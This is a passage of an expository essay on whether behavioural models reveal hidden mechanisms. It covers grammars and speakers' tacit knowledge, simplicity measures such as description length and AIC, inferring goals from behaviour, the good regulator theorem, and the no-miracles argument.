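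## Whether a grammar describes something in the speaker

In linguistics, a grammar is a finite set of rules that generates the sentences of a language and gives each one a structure. Linguists build grammars from what speakers say and which strings of words they accept or reject, so a grammar is a behavioural model, and it has many internal parts. Since the 1930s, linguists have disagreed about whether those parts correspond to anything in the speaker.

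### Guessing about the mind

In 1935 the American linguist W. F. Twaddell tried to define the phoneme. Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish words in a language, such as the *p* and *b* of "pin" and "bin". Twaddell rejected any definition of them as something in the mind, because "we have no right to guess about the linguistic workings of an inaccessible 'mind'". He argued that all our information about a person's mind comes from that person's behaviour, so someone who explains the behaviour by the mind has only named an unknown cause and then cited the name as the cause.

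Twaddell was restating the position of Leonard Bloomfield, then a leading figure in American linguistics. Stainton (2014), in *Philosophy of Linguistics*, summarises the position as holding that a word or sentence is a set of utterances, and a language is a set of such sets. Each utterance is a physical event or object, such as a sound wave or an ink mark. On this view, the linguist's job is to collect utterances and classify their parts.

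Twaddell's complaint is fair if the only evidence for a hidden cause is the fact it was meant to explain. It is weaker if the same cause also explains many other facts. Chomsky (1968) thought the term "behavioural science" shifted attention to the evidence and away from what the evidence might reveal. He compared it to calling natural science "the science of meter readings".

The philosopher Jerrold Katz had made a detailed case for the opposite view in 1964. He argued that speakers of a language share a complicated mechanism that nobody can observe directly, and that a grammar is a theory of this mechanism. Speech is one of its effects, so linguists can explain facts about speech by showing that a mechanism with the structure the grammar describes would cause them. Linguists who only classify utterances cannot explain them this way.

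Katz placed the mechanism in the brain and claimed that it closely matches the grammar. In his view, the parts of a grammar that deal with syntax, sound and meaning correspond to separate submechanisms. Each rule corresponds to an operation, and the rules are ordered because some operations have to happen before others. The linguist Charles Hockett had asked what it could mean to say that "baked" is formed from "bake" by adding a suffix, if "bake" did not come first historically. Katz's answer was that "bake" comes first in the working of the mechanism. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, quotes a looser claim from a 1974 paper by Chomsky and Katz, that a speaker's grammar "must structurally correspond to some features of brain mechanism".

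Botha's *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism* (1979) examined how linguists get from a successful explanation to a claim of this sort. One of Chomsky's examples was "Violins are easy to play sonatas on". English speakers accept the question "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?" but not "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?" Chomsky's explanation was that a phrase such as "what sonatas" starts later in the sentence and moves to the front, but generally cannot leave a clause that contains another wh-word, such as "which". He proposed that "to play sonatas on" is such a clause, beginning with an unpronounced "which", so "what sonatas" cannot leave it.

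An instrumentalist could accept all of this as a way of predicting which questions speakers will reject. Chomsky went further and claimed that the hidden clause and the mental computation that moves the phrase exist. Botha objected that this claim was too vague to test. Chomsky described grammars as giving abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet, which left unclear what he thought existed and what evidence could show he was wrong. Botha wanted to repair this approach rather than abandon it, and argued that it needed evidence from outside the usual data of grammar.

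### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, had already asked linguists for better evidence. He imagined two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that generate exactly the same sentences. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

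Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, because rules fit any behaviour they describe correctly. But each grammar guides only half of the boys. A rule that guides behaviour helps cause it, and Quine said that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* makes the same distinction with the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements satisfy complicated equations that she does not need to know.

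For Chomsky (1965), linguistic theory was about what an ideal speaker-listener knows, setting aside slips and limits of memory. He wanted something between fitting and guiding, where a grammar can guide speakers who are unable to state its rules. If two grammars generate the same sentences, then, it may be that only one is the speakers' own. Quine agreed that speakers must have some habit of building sentences out of parts, since there is no end to the sentences they can produce, but he doubted that they unconsciously preferred one of two grammars with the same output.

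Suppose one grammar divides "Ann saw Bob" into "Ann saw" and "Bob", and the other divides it into "Ann" and "saw Bob". Quine thought it would be useless to ask native speakers which is right, because linguists had not yet worked out what the question meant. He did not think simplicity would help either. Linguists will drop a hopelessly complicated grammar without making any claim about speakers' minds, so such a claim matters only if both grammars are manageable.

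Quine required the difference between the grammars to show up in how speakers are disposed to behave, not just in which strings they accept. He suggested looking at which transformations and inferences they make. In English, such evidence does not all favour one grouping. Speakers accept "Ann saw Bob, and Carl did so too", where "did so" replaces "saw Bob". They also accept "Ann saw, and Carl heard, Bob", where "Ann saw" seems to be a unit.

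Chomsky's best-known reply dates from 1986. Johnson, in *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, describes it as an appeal to ordinary scientific practice. Chemists cannot deduce the structure of benzene from their data, but they believe in the structure that their best theory describes, and revise it if they have to. Linguists may do the same. If their best theory of how a person called Jones speaks includes certain rules, they may conclude that those rules guide Jones. (Chomsky also proposed a measure of simplicity for choosing between grammars.)

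King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that Chomsky's comparison does not answer Quine's criticisms. It does seem a good reply to Twaddell, who objected to any guessing about hidden causes. But when chemists have two proposed structures for a molecule, they can usually say which further observations would favour one over the other. Quine was asking linguists to do the same for grammars, and he allowed that clear criteria might convince him.

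### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested such criteria in 1981. He was writing about theories of meaning, which state what each sentence of a language means, but the problem is the same. His example is a language with ten names, including *a* for John and *b* for Harry, and ten predicates, including *F* for "is bald" and *G* for "is happy". Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so the language has 100 sentences. The sentence *Fa*, for example, means that John is bald.

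One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining them. Both assign the same meanings to the same sentences, so a speaker who understands them all fits both theories.

The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) quotes Evans's proposal for deciding between the two theories. On his proposal, someone tacitly knows a theory if they have a disposition for each expression that has its own axiom. A speaker who matches the 21-axiom theory has a single state that helps them understand all ten sentences containing *a*, while a speaker who matches the list has ten separate states. The difference appears when the speaker learns, forgets or corrects something.

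| What happens to the speaker | If they match the list | If they match the 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing nine names and all the predicates, they learn one sentence with the tenth name | They understand one new sentence | They understand ten new sentences |
| An injury destroys what corresponds to one axiom | They lose one sentence | They lose ten sentences that share a word, or all 100 if they lose the rule for combining |
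| They find out from one sentence that *F* means "is bearded" | They reinterpret one sentence | They reinterpret ten sentences |

The two speakers are behaviourally equivalent only if the experimenter just tests which sentences they understand. An experimenter who can also teach them new words can tell them apart without looking inside either one, because a lesson is also an input. An injury, however, changes the system itself. Similarly, a welded contact reveals a difference between Ashby's two relay circuits that was invisible while both worked.

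Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal, also considered a theory with only 20 axioms. It has no separate rule for combining words, because each predicate's axiom specifies what the predicate means after any name. On either compositional theory, a speaker who lost a name would lose ten sentences, but Davies thought that patterns of revision could still separate the two theories. Suppose everyone began using these sentences to describe how things were yesterday. A speaker with a separate combining rule could reinterpret all 100 sentences by changing that rule once, while a speaker who matches the 20-axiom theory would have to change the ten predicates one by one.

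### What learning and loss leave open

Davies showed that patterns of loss can be misleading. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient, and we can suppose that one kind arrives along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to a row fails, the speaker forgets ten sentences that share a name, just as someone who had lost the axiom for that name would, even though this speaker has no stored item for the name.

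Davies replied that the supply lines do not respond to the information in the cells, and that revision would expose the difference. If the speaker corrects the meaning in one cell, the other cells in its row stay as they were. The blog post asks why nobody could tell a similar story about revision. We might add a device that notices each correction and makes the matching change along the row or column. But the device would have to work out what the ten old meanings had in common and replace it in every cell, so it looks more like an odd way of building a compositional speaker than a counterexample.

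Evans's data can therefore give good reason to reject the plain list, but they still fit more than one mechanism. In each, something shared affects how the speaker understands all ten sentences containing *a*. It might be one stored entry or ten linked ones.

The data also do not determine what the shared thing stands for. Suppose each of the ten people has exactly one birth certificate. We could rewrite the 21 axioms so that *a* stands for John's birth certificate and *F* is true of a certificate if the person it describes is bald. *Fa* is still true exactly when John is bald, and the patterns in the table stay the same. The philosopher Crispin Wright similarly objected that matching a theory to the causal structure in a speaker might show only that the speaker responds to the form of sentences and not to their meaning. Alexander Miller answered that if the theory has to give the right meanings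 for sentences, it is a theory of meaning.

Philosophers also dispute whether "knowledge" is the right word. Wright (1986) describes a view on which the axioms state genuine beliefs that speakers hold, mostly without realising it. Evans denied this by comparing a person with a rat. A rat that has been ill after eating something will avoid that food, but its "belief" leads it to do nothing else. A person who believes the same food is poisonous can also keep it from their family, or take small daily doses to build up resistance. Evans thought speakers' tacit knowledge of their language is like the rat's state, because it shows only in speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that it is not knowledge. Even so, a state can cause behaviour without being a belief, and Evans's evidence concerns causes.

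### Whether linguistics has to be about speakers

In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), the philosopher Michael Devitt argued that linguistics is not part of psychology. In his view, a grammar describes a "linguistic reality" made up of the words and sentences speakers produce, and speakers are largely ignorant of the facts about it. If he is right, both grammars in Quine's story can be true, even if neither matches anything in a speaker's head. King sees this as a way to accept Quine's criticisms without giving up Chomsky's kind of grammar.

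In *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, a hostile review, Slezak says that Devitt is repeating an objection that Quine and others made in the early 1970s. Slezak quotes a 1965 footnote in which Chomsky says that the dispute over mentalism concerns only "goals and interests", not truth. That seems too broad, since Katz's claims about the brain are either true or false. But it is reasonable to say that linguists can choose whether to study sentences or speakers.

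However, it may be hard to study sentences without saying something about speakers. Stainton points out that the *t* in "two" comes with a puff of breath that the *t* in "stare" lacks. English speakers hear them as the same sound, but in Thai the difference can distinguish two words. What counts as the same word therefore depends partly on how people hear it. This is a problem for anyone who treats a sentence as a purely physical event, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of rules to another.

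Stainton thinks that languages have physical, mental, abstract and social sides, and that any kind of evidence might be relevant. Katz changed his mind, and Stainton lists Katz's later work among the defences of Platonism, the view that languages are abstract objects, as numbers are often thought to be. On this view, a grammar could be correct in the way that arithmetic is, whatever goes on in people's heads.

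A psychologist may still want to use a grammar to describe the mechanism that lets a person understand a sentence they have never heard before. If Devitt is right, the psychologist cannot justify this just by showing that the grammar describes the sentences correctly.

### How many grammars a speaker has

Balcarras argues that even a fairly complete account of the mechanism may not pick out a single grammar. He starts from functionalism, which defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Knowing a grammar G then means having a relation to it, which he calls N, that depends on the state of the brain and has the right effects. In a simplified version, the required effect is that hearing a sentence generated by G normally leads the person to give it the meaning G assigns.

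A different grammar, G′, can assign the same meanings as G to the same sentences but different meanings to some of the phrases inside them. We can define a new relation, N\*, that a person has to G′ exactly when they have N to G. Anyone who has N\* to G′ will normally give each sentence the meaning that G′ assigns, because G assigns that meaning too. N\* therefore plays the required causal role just as well as N does, and the same brain state counts as knowing G′.

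A defender could add that the person must also interpret phrases as the grammar requires. Balcarras replies with a "bent grammar", David Lewis's term, which agrees with G on every phrase shorter than 100,000 words but gives some longer ones absurd meanings. For example, a noun phrase that begins "the swan boat race trophy case" and goes on for long enough might mean the same as "the cat". Nobody would understand it that way, but the functional account has to allow for such failures, because nobody would understand a phrase of 300 trillion words as G requires either.

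If only one relation may play the role, nobody knows any grammar, but if several may, everyone knows a huge number of grammars that disagree. Balcarras concludes that either knowing a grammar does not determine what a speaker's words mean, or it is not a functional state. He prefers the first conclusion but does not claim to have established it.

A bent grammar closely resembles the 204-state rival to the parity machine, which behaved correctly until just after the experimenter stopped testing. The example describes a single brain state in different ways, so the argument does not show that the brain lacks a definite mechanism. One could try to exclude bent grammars by requiring the rules to match separate parts of the brain, as Chalmers required for his automata. A bent grammar would then need some part of the brain to respond differently to phrases of 100,000 words than to shorter ones.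 Such a part is very unlikely to exist, but that judgement relies on knowledge of brains or on a preference for simpler rules.

Johnson accepts that many grammars fit a speaker equally well, and looks for what they have in common. Linguists call two theories notational variants if they differ only in notation. Two theories pass Johnson's test for this if they have all the same empirical consequences, including those nobody has worked out yet.

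Johnson compares grammars with temperature scales. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale. On both scales, however, the gap between the second and third temperatures is twice the gap between the first and second. He counts a feature as empirically meaningful only if all the equivalent scales share it. Linguists already treat diagrams this way. They can show the structure of a sentence with a branching tree or with brackets, and nobody thinks the angles between the branches matter.

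On this approach, linguists should ask which features of a grammar guide the speaker, rather than whether the particular grammar does. Johnson's answer is the features that all its notational variants share. This is an attractive way to state a claim about hidden structure, and it resembles Kalman's result for linear systems, where a change of coordinates can alter the connections but not the decay rates.

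How much it preserves depends on how different the variants are. An anonymous reviewer worried that equivalent grammars might be too unlike one another to guide a speaker in the same way. Johnson replied that if they share very little, none of them had much empirical content. This is a problem for Chomsky's side. If no evidence of any kind could distinguish the grammar that groups "Ann saw" from the one that groups "saw Bob", the grouping would count as notation, and such groupings are much of what linguists hoped to discover.

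But Quine's two grammars need not be notational variants in this sense, because he assumed only that they generate the same sentences. Evans's two theories are not notational variants, since they lead to different predictions about learning. More evidence can also give meaning to a feature that had none. Johnson notes that if physicists take into account where the true zero of temperature lies, the equivalent scales differ only in the size of their units. The ratio of two temperatures is then the same on all of them, so "twice as hot" is a claim about the world.

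## Simplicity as a reason to believe in hidden parts

Linguists who have two grammars for the same sentences usually keep the shorter one. They might do so because it is easier to use, because they expect it to predict new cases better, or because they think it is more likely to match the underlying mechanism. An instrumentalist can accept the first two reasons and reject the third. In *Parsimony*, the philosopher Elliott Sober is puzzled by how a theory's simplicity could bear on whether it is true or will predict accurately. He finds it unsurprising that people like simple theories and handle them easily.

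People also measure simplicity in different ways. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the number of meaningful components in a model from its flexibility, the range of data it could accommodate. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. Similarly, the 204-state rival to the parity machine has 102 times as many states but is no more flexible, because each machine allows only one output after any sequence of inputs.

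### Why the simpler model might be the true one

Galileo held that nature is simple and that scientists have to show this in each case. Chomsky (2021), in *Simplicity and the form of grammars*, thinks centuries of success have made this a fair principle to adopt. He also quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who found it astonishing that the basic relations in physics become simpler as physicists analyse things into finer elements. That is good evidence about the laws of physics, but much weaker evidence about relays, memories or grammars. These are large arrangements of parts, which can be complicated even when the laws they obey are simple. The forked relay circuit, for example, obeys the same laws of electricity as the plain one.

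A less flexible model also gains some support when it fits the record, because it ruled out more possible outcomes in advance. Suppose one person explains a lamp's behaviour by the parity machine, and another proposes a parity machine that will go wrong at some unknown input between the 1st and the 1,000th, each equally likely. After 100 correct readings, the first proposal has given the record a probability of 1 and the second has given it 0.9, so the evidence slightly favours the first. If the second person had said from the start that the fault would come at the 101st input, both proposals would have given the record a probability of 1, and flexibility would be no reason to prefer either.

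Another argument is that a model with fewer parts involves fewer claims that could be false. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1865 that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B when A is enough. This is a good reason to say nothing about B, because A can't be less probable than A and B together, but it is not a reason to claim that B is false. Someone who sees only the modulo-4 counter's lamp can safely say that the box separates odd from even, but Mill's argument gives no reason to add that it makes no further distinction.

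### Chomsky's evaluation measure

Chomsky gave a more specific reason for expecting the simplest grammar to be the real one. A child hears a limited sample of a language, and many grammars fit it. He proposed that people are born with a language faculty that limits which grammars are possible and includes a procedure for choosing among them. If the procedure ranks grammars by simplicity, linguists who rank them the same way should arrive at the grammar in the child's head. Simplicity would then be evidence about that grammar because it helped determine which one the child acquired.

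The obvious measure is the number of symbols in the rules, but Chomsky found it too crude. Two rules cover verb phrases such as "read the book in the library" and "read the book":

verb phrase → verb, object, place phrase

verb phrase → verb, object

Together they contain seven symbols. So does a much stranger pair, in which the first rule puts the place phrase first and the verb last while the second stays the same. Linguists can mark an optional element with brackets, though, which reduces the ordinary pair to a single rule with four symbols:

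verb phrase → verb, object, (place phrase)

Brackets cannot shorten the strange pair, so it still costs seven.

When linguists adopt brackets, they predict that languages will often have optional elements in fixed places and that children will look for them. Chomsky pointed out in 1965 that a different notation would favour different patterns. For example, linguists could invent a symbol that lets words rotate, with the first word moving to the end. Rotating "yesterday John arrived" gives "John arrived yesterday", and English speakers say both. But children who hear both do not conclude that "arrived yesterday John" is also possible, so linguists who adopted a notation favouring rotations would make a false prediction.

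Chomsky defined simplicity within his theory of language, so evidence can count against the definition as it can against any other part of the theory. This is a good answer to the view that simplicity is a matter of taste. But if linguists choose abbreviations that make the grammars they already favour short, the shortness of those grammars adds no support. The abbreviations need independent evidence, from other languages or from experiments on what people learn.

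The simplicity measure is also hard to apply. In his early work on Hebrew, Chomsky had to calculate by hand, and he could show only that swapping two neighbouring rules never made his grammar simpler. A larger rearrangement might have. Linguists have rarely tried to apply the measure on a large scale since. Work on sentence structure has concentrated instead on narrowing the range of grammars that a child could consider, which leaves fewer grammars to compare for simplicity.

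### Description length

One mathematical measure of an object's simplicity is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints an exact description of it. A short program can print a million 0s by repeating one instruction, but a program that prints a million random digits usually has to contain nearly all of them.

The answer depends on the programming language. Suppose a language for describing lamps has the word ODD, for a lamp that shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It also has the phrase FLIP *k* MOD *m*, which reverses the lamp whenever the number of inputs so far leaves a remainder of *k* after division by *m*. The parity machine's description is ODD. The 204-state rival's lamp is wrong after 101 inputs and then once in every 102, so its description is ODD FLIP 101 MOD 102.

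A second language lacks the word ODD but has the word TWISTED, which describes a lamp that behaves like the rival's. Reversing a lamp twice restores it, so the parity machine's description in this language is TWISTED FLIP 101 MOD 102.

| Model | Words in the first language | Words in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| Parity machine | 1 | 5 |
| 204-state rival | 5 | 1 |

Both machines fit the same record of 100 inputs, but the two languages rank them in opposite orders.

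Speakers of the first language can borrow the new word by adding a seven-word definition, "TWISTED means ODD FLIP 101 MOD 102". So no model needs more than seven extra words in the first language, and the same is true in the other direction. With real programming languages, a program that translates one language into the other does the same job as the definition. Its length does not depend on the model, so the two languages agree about which of two models is simpler when the models' description lengths differ by much more than the length of the translator.

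But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for their favourite theory. Deciding which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

Counting states does not avoid the difficulty. The parity machine has 2 states and its rival has 204 in any vocabulary, but the number depends on the kind of machine, and a box with a tape can need far fewer states than one without. Most people would reject TWISTED as an unreasonable word, but their reason comes from experience with devices.

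### Fewer parameters and better predictions

A model's parameters are the numbers that a scientist adjusts to fit it to the data. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed why having fewer of them can improve prediction. Any set of measurements contains accidents that will not recur, and extra parameters allow the model to fit these as well as the lasting pattern. Statisticians often score the fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Akaike proved that, under certain conditions, this score is too optimistic about new data by about 1 for each parameter. A better estimate of how well the model will predict is therefore:

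log-likelihood − number of parameters

Statisticians usually multiply this by −2 and call the result Akaike's information criterion, or AIC.

A false model can do better on this test than a true one. Suppose people take 400 ms on average to pull a lever with the right hand and 401 ms with the left. A researcher times ten pulls with each hand, and the times for each hand have a standard deviation of 20 ms. One model correctly uses a separate average for each hand, while the other wrongly uses a single average for both.

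Each separate average uses only ten pulls, so its expected squared error is 20²/10, or 40. The single average uses all twenty, so its expected squared error is 20 from the scatter, plus 0.25 because its expected value is half a millisecond from each true value. The false model, which has the single average, will therefore predict the next pulls better on average. If the researcher knows how large the scatter is, adding the second average will raise the log-likelihood by only about 0.5 on average, which is less than the penalty of 1 for adding it.

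Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's result to philosophers' attention in 1994. The result explains why scientists who want good predictions should care about simplicity, even if they have no opinion on whether nature is simple. Sober adds in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* that scientists often decline to reject models they know to be false. A scientist with the lever data would be wise to do the same.

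Forster and Sober also saw a way to abuse the criterion. Someone can fit a very flexible curve to the data, fix every parameter at its fitted value, and present the result as a model with nothing left to adjust. The model fits as well as before but incurs no penalty for adjustable parameters. Akaike's correction does not cover this case, because the data have already been used to choose the model. Using fewer parameters also does not always improve predictions. Dubova and colleagues point out that wrong simplifying assumptions make predictions worse, and that some models with more parameters than data points predict surprisingly well.

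Akaike's argument also gives no reason to prefer one behaviourally equivalent model over another. The plain and forked relay circuits have no adjustable parameters and produce the same outputs, so they receive the same score. Anyone who believes in the plain circuit because it has fewer contacts needs a different argument.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann studied a case in which simplicity fails as a guide to hidden parts, even though the observer knows everything about the behaviour. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, given that people often act against their own interests.

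Their observer knows a person's whole policy, π, which gives the person's action in every situation. The observer tries to split the policy into two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents the person's goals by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

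Suppose a man presses the snooze button when his alarm rings at 7.00, gets up at 7.10 and is late for work. Many different pairs of a goal and a way of choosing actions would fit this behaviour.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To be at work on time | He gives too much weight to the next ten minutes |
| Nothing, since every action has a reward of 0 | He does the same things whatever he wants |
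| To press the button at 7.00 and get up at 7.10, for their own sake | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Above all, not to do either of these things | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To be late for work | He does what the first planner would do for the opposite goal |

The third row shows how to build a reward function from any policy. If we give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, a planner that takes the highest reward will reproduce the policy. The fourth row reverses both the planner and the reward in the third row, and the last row does the same to the first. In general, if a planner p and a reward R fit the policy, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward.

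The three pairs in the middle are degenerate, because they put the whole policy into one hidden part and leave almost nothing for the other to do. One might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude them, but it does not. Let K be description length:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. K(π) is therefore at most K(p, R) plus a small constant, for any pair that fits.
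2. Given the policy, a short instruction also produces each degenerate pair. For the second row it is "follow π whatever the reward".
3. The description length of a degenerate pair is therefore at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.

The man's real goals and planner are one of the pairs that fit, so they can't be simpler than the degenerate pairs by more than a small constant. Reversing a pair also takes only a short instruction, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a man who wants to be on time from one who wants to be late. The constants are small only in a reasonable language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define partly by this requirement. They also considered measures that count a program's running time and found that the problem remains.

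The claim that the real pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They argue that an accurate account of human bias has to be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so an account has to be based on one of many possible sets of judgements.

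However, the policy already contains much of this detail. If the shortest program for the policy works by applying the man's real planner to his real goals, the real pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones. These pairs would then tie on simplicity, and they would still include one with the opposite goals.

The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A common assumption in machine learning is that people usually choose the better option and make errors at random. This gives the wrong answer when someone repeats the same mistake. For example, an observer who watched the man for a month might decide that he liked being late. Other researchers assume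 a particular bias, such as overvaluing the near future, and infer its strength together with the person's goals. A method from 2019, which Armstrong and Mindermann thought promising, starts with a planner that is close to rational and adjusts it to fit systematically irrational behaviour. All these methods rely on an added assumption, so they are consistent with the theorem.

An observer might also look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations. If we found that she used a procedure that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above a half, we would conclude that she wanted the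 money. But we would first have to know what in her brain represented the cards and what represented Bob's manner.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby seemed to have shown that if a regulator, such as a thermostat, is both successful and simple, its structure must match that of the system it regulates. An event in the system and an action by the regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, even if they are undesirable, as when a thermostat keeps a room at exactly −10°C. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

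The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in response to the same event, where the two actions lead to different outcomes. This regulator could make its outcomes vary less by choosing the action with the more common outcome more often, so it is not yet as successful as possible. In the most successful regulators, therefore, all the actions taken in response to the same event must lead to the same outcome, and we can drop all but one of them without making the regulator less successful. The resulting rule assigns one action to each event in the system, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind the simplest.

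For instance, if it is 5°C outside and the room should be at 20°C, the thermostat always adds 15 degrees of heating. The rule matches outside temperatures with heater settings, and this matching is a model in the sense used here.

The matching can preserve almost nothing about the system. A bolt keeps a door closed no matter who pushes it, so its rule assigns the same action to every event. Under the theorem, the bolt is a model of the people outside, even though it preserves no difference between them. "Simplest" is just as weak a requirement, since it excludes only needless randomness. A regulator with a hundred spare relays qualifies if it always responds to the same event in the same way, while one that tosses a coin between two equally good actions does not.

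Conant and Ashby claimed an isomorphism in the paper's abstract but proved only this rule, which may assign the same action to many events. They related it to a definition for black boxes that ignores internal states. They also admitted that isomorphism has so many definitions that a writer might seem able to make a claim like their title true "simply by adjusting the definitions".

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that the theorem's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. The proof shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then chooses its action, not that the regulator does this internally. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats his complaint that the original title and summary are misleading.

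In an example from Conant and Ashby, ice-cold air blows past a cow and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat before the brain cools. We could describe the cow as predicting how far its blood would cool and then cancelling the change. A direct connection of the right strength from skin to muscle would have the same effect. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment, but their proof allows either arrangement.

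Wentworth gives a modified theorem, with a condition under which the best minimal regulator must build an internal model. Such a condition might, for example, require the regulator to store what it has observed before it learns which of many tasks it will face. The more varied the tasks, the more distinctions it has to keep, although, as with the reduced machine, this does not determine what the store is made of.

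### Spare parts and the cost of keeping them

Systems that have evolved or learned often contain more than their behaviour requires. People have two kidneys but can live with one. Engineers can often delete many of the connections in a trained neural network with little effect on its outputs. The smallest mechanism that could produce such a system's behaviour is therefore probably not the one it has.

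A defender of simplicity can reply that natural selection should tend to remove nerve tissue that contributes nothing, since the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Chomsky makes a different argument about language. He cites evidence that the core of the language faculty appeared rather suddenly, at about the same time as modern humans, and has not changed since, so he expects it to be simple. He attributes most of the complexity of languages to the way people turn sentence structures into speech or signs. But a faculty that appeared suddenly might have reused older parts of the brain that are more complicated than language needs.

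Pressure towards economy is good evidence only if we know what is being economised. Natural selection may save energy through an arrangement that takes longer to describe. Training can even favour redundant parts. Many training methods add a penalty equal to the sum of the squares of a network's weights. Splitting a hidden unit with an output weight of 3 into two identical units with output weights of 1.5 leaves the output unchanged but cuts this part of the penalty from 9 to 4.5. The second unit also needs its own copy of the incoming weights, but if their squares add up to less than 4.5, the network with the redundant unit has the lower penalty.

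## Successful prediction as a reason to believe in hidden parts

A model that keeps predicting a system's behaviour correctly can seem too successful to be wrong about the system's hidden parts. Philosophers call this reasoning the no-miracles argument and usually apply it to science as a whole. Dyck (2023), in *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy*, quotes Hilary Putnam's 1975 version: "realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

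For a single model of a single black box, the argument goes like this:

1. The model predicts the box's behaviour successfully.
2. Unless this success is a miracle, meaning an enormous coincidence, the box must have parts that match the model's.
3. Therefore, unless there has been an enormous coincidence, the box has these parts.

*Bayesian "No Miracles Argument" and the priors of truth* sets out the general argument in similar steps and finds the claim in step 2 false as it stands. For example, the parity machine predicts the modulo-4 counter's lamp perfectly without having the counter's four states, and this is not a coincidence. One response, Niiniluoto's, is to take success as support only for the claim that a theory is close to the truth. This weaker conclusion fits the parity machine, which is correct but incomplete, but not the one-unit tanh network, which matched every output of a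 box that contained no such unit.

Colin Howson and others objected that the argument ignores how common true models are to begin with. Suppose people propose 1,000 models of various boxes, and only ten are right about the parts. All ten predict successfully, but so do about 50 (5%) of the other 990. A successful model then has only about a one in six chance of being right. Devitt (2019), in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, replies that the argument defends realism only about a quite restricted group of current theories. If true models are common in that group, a successful one is probably true. But someone with a behavioural model still has to show that it belongs to such a group, and can't do so from its predictions alone.

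Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, points out that scientists usually accept an explanation only if it makes new predictions or unifies facts that seemed unrelated, and argues that realism does neither. This is a good objection to realism as an explanation of why science in general succeeds, but it has less force against a claim about one mechanism, because such a claim can make new predictions. For example, if a counter's second relay flips when the first goes off, we can work out what should happen if the first relay sticks. Worrall (2011), in *The no miracles intuition and the no miracles argument*, similarly contrasts a very modest version of the no-miracles idea, which he finds in Henri Poincaré and others, with a more ambitious argument that he thinks was bound to fail.

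### Fit, new cases and new effects

How strongly a successful prediction supports a belief in hidden parts depends on what the model predicted. Suppose someone watches the 15p coin machine for a day and proposes that it contains a notched wheel, which a 5p coin turns by one notch and a 10p coin by two.

The person who proposed the wheel chose it because it fits everything the machine did that day. *Bayesian “No Miracles Argument” and the priors of truth* attributes this kind of success to the skill and patience of theorists.

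The next day, the model correctly predicts what the hatch will do after sequences of coins that nobody had tried. These predictions are better evidence, since the inventor could not adjust the wheel to fit the results. They count against any model that works only for the sequences already seen. But they do not favour the wheel over a pair of relays with the same four-state table, because both predict the same openings.

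Then someone puts an ear to the case. If the wheel turns at a steady speed, it should whirr for twice as long after a 10p coin as after a 5p coin. Nobody used sounds to build the model, and the four-state table implies nothing about them. If the whirr does last twice as long, the person who proposed the wheel has predicted a new kind of effect, and anyone who still believes in the relays has to explain the difference some other way.

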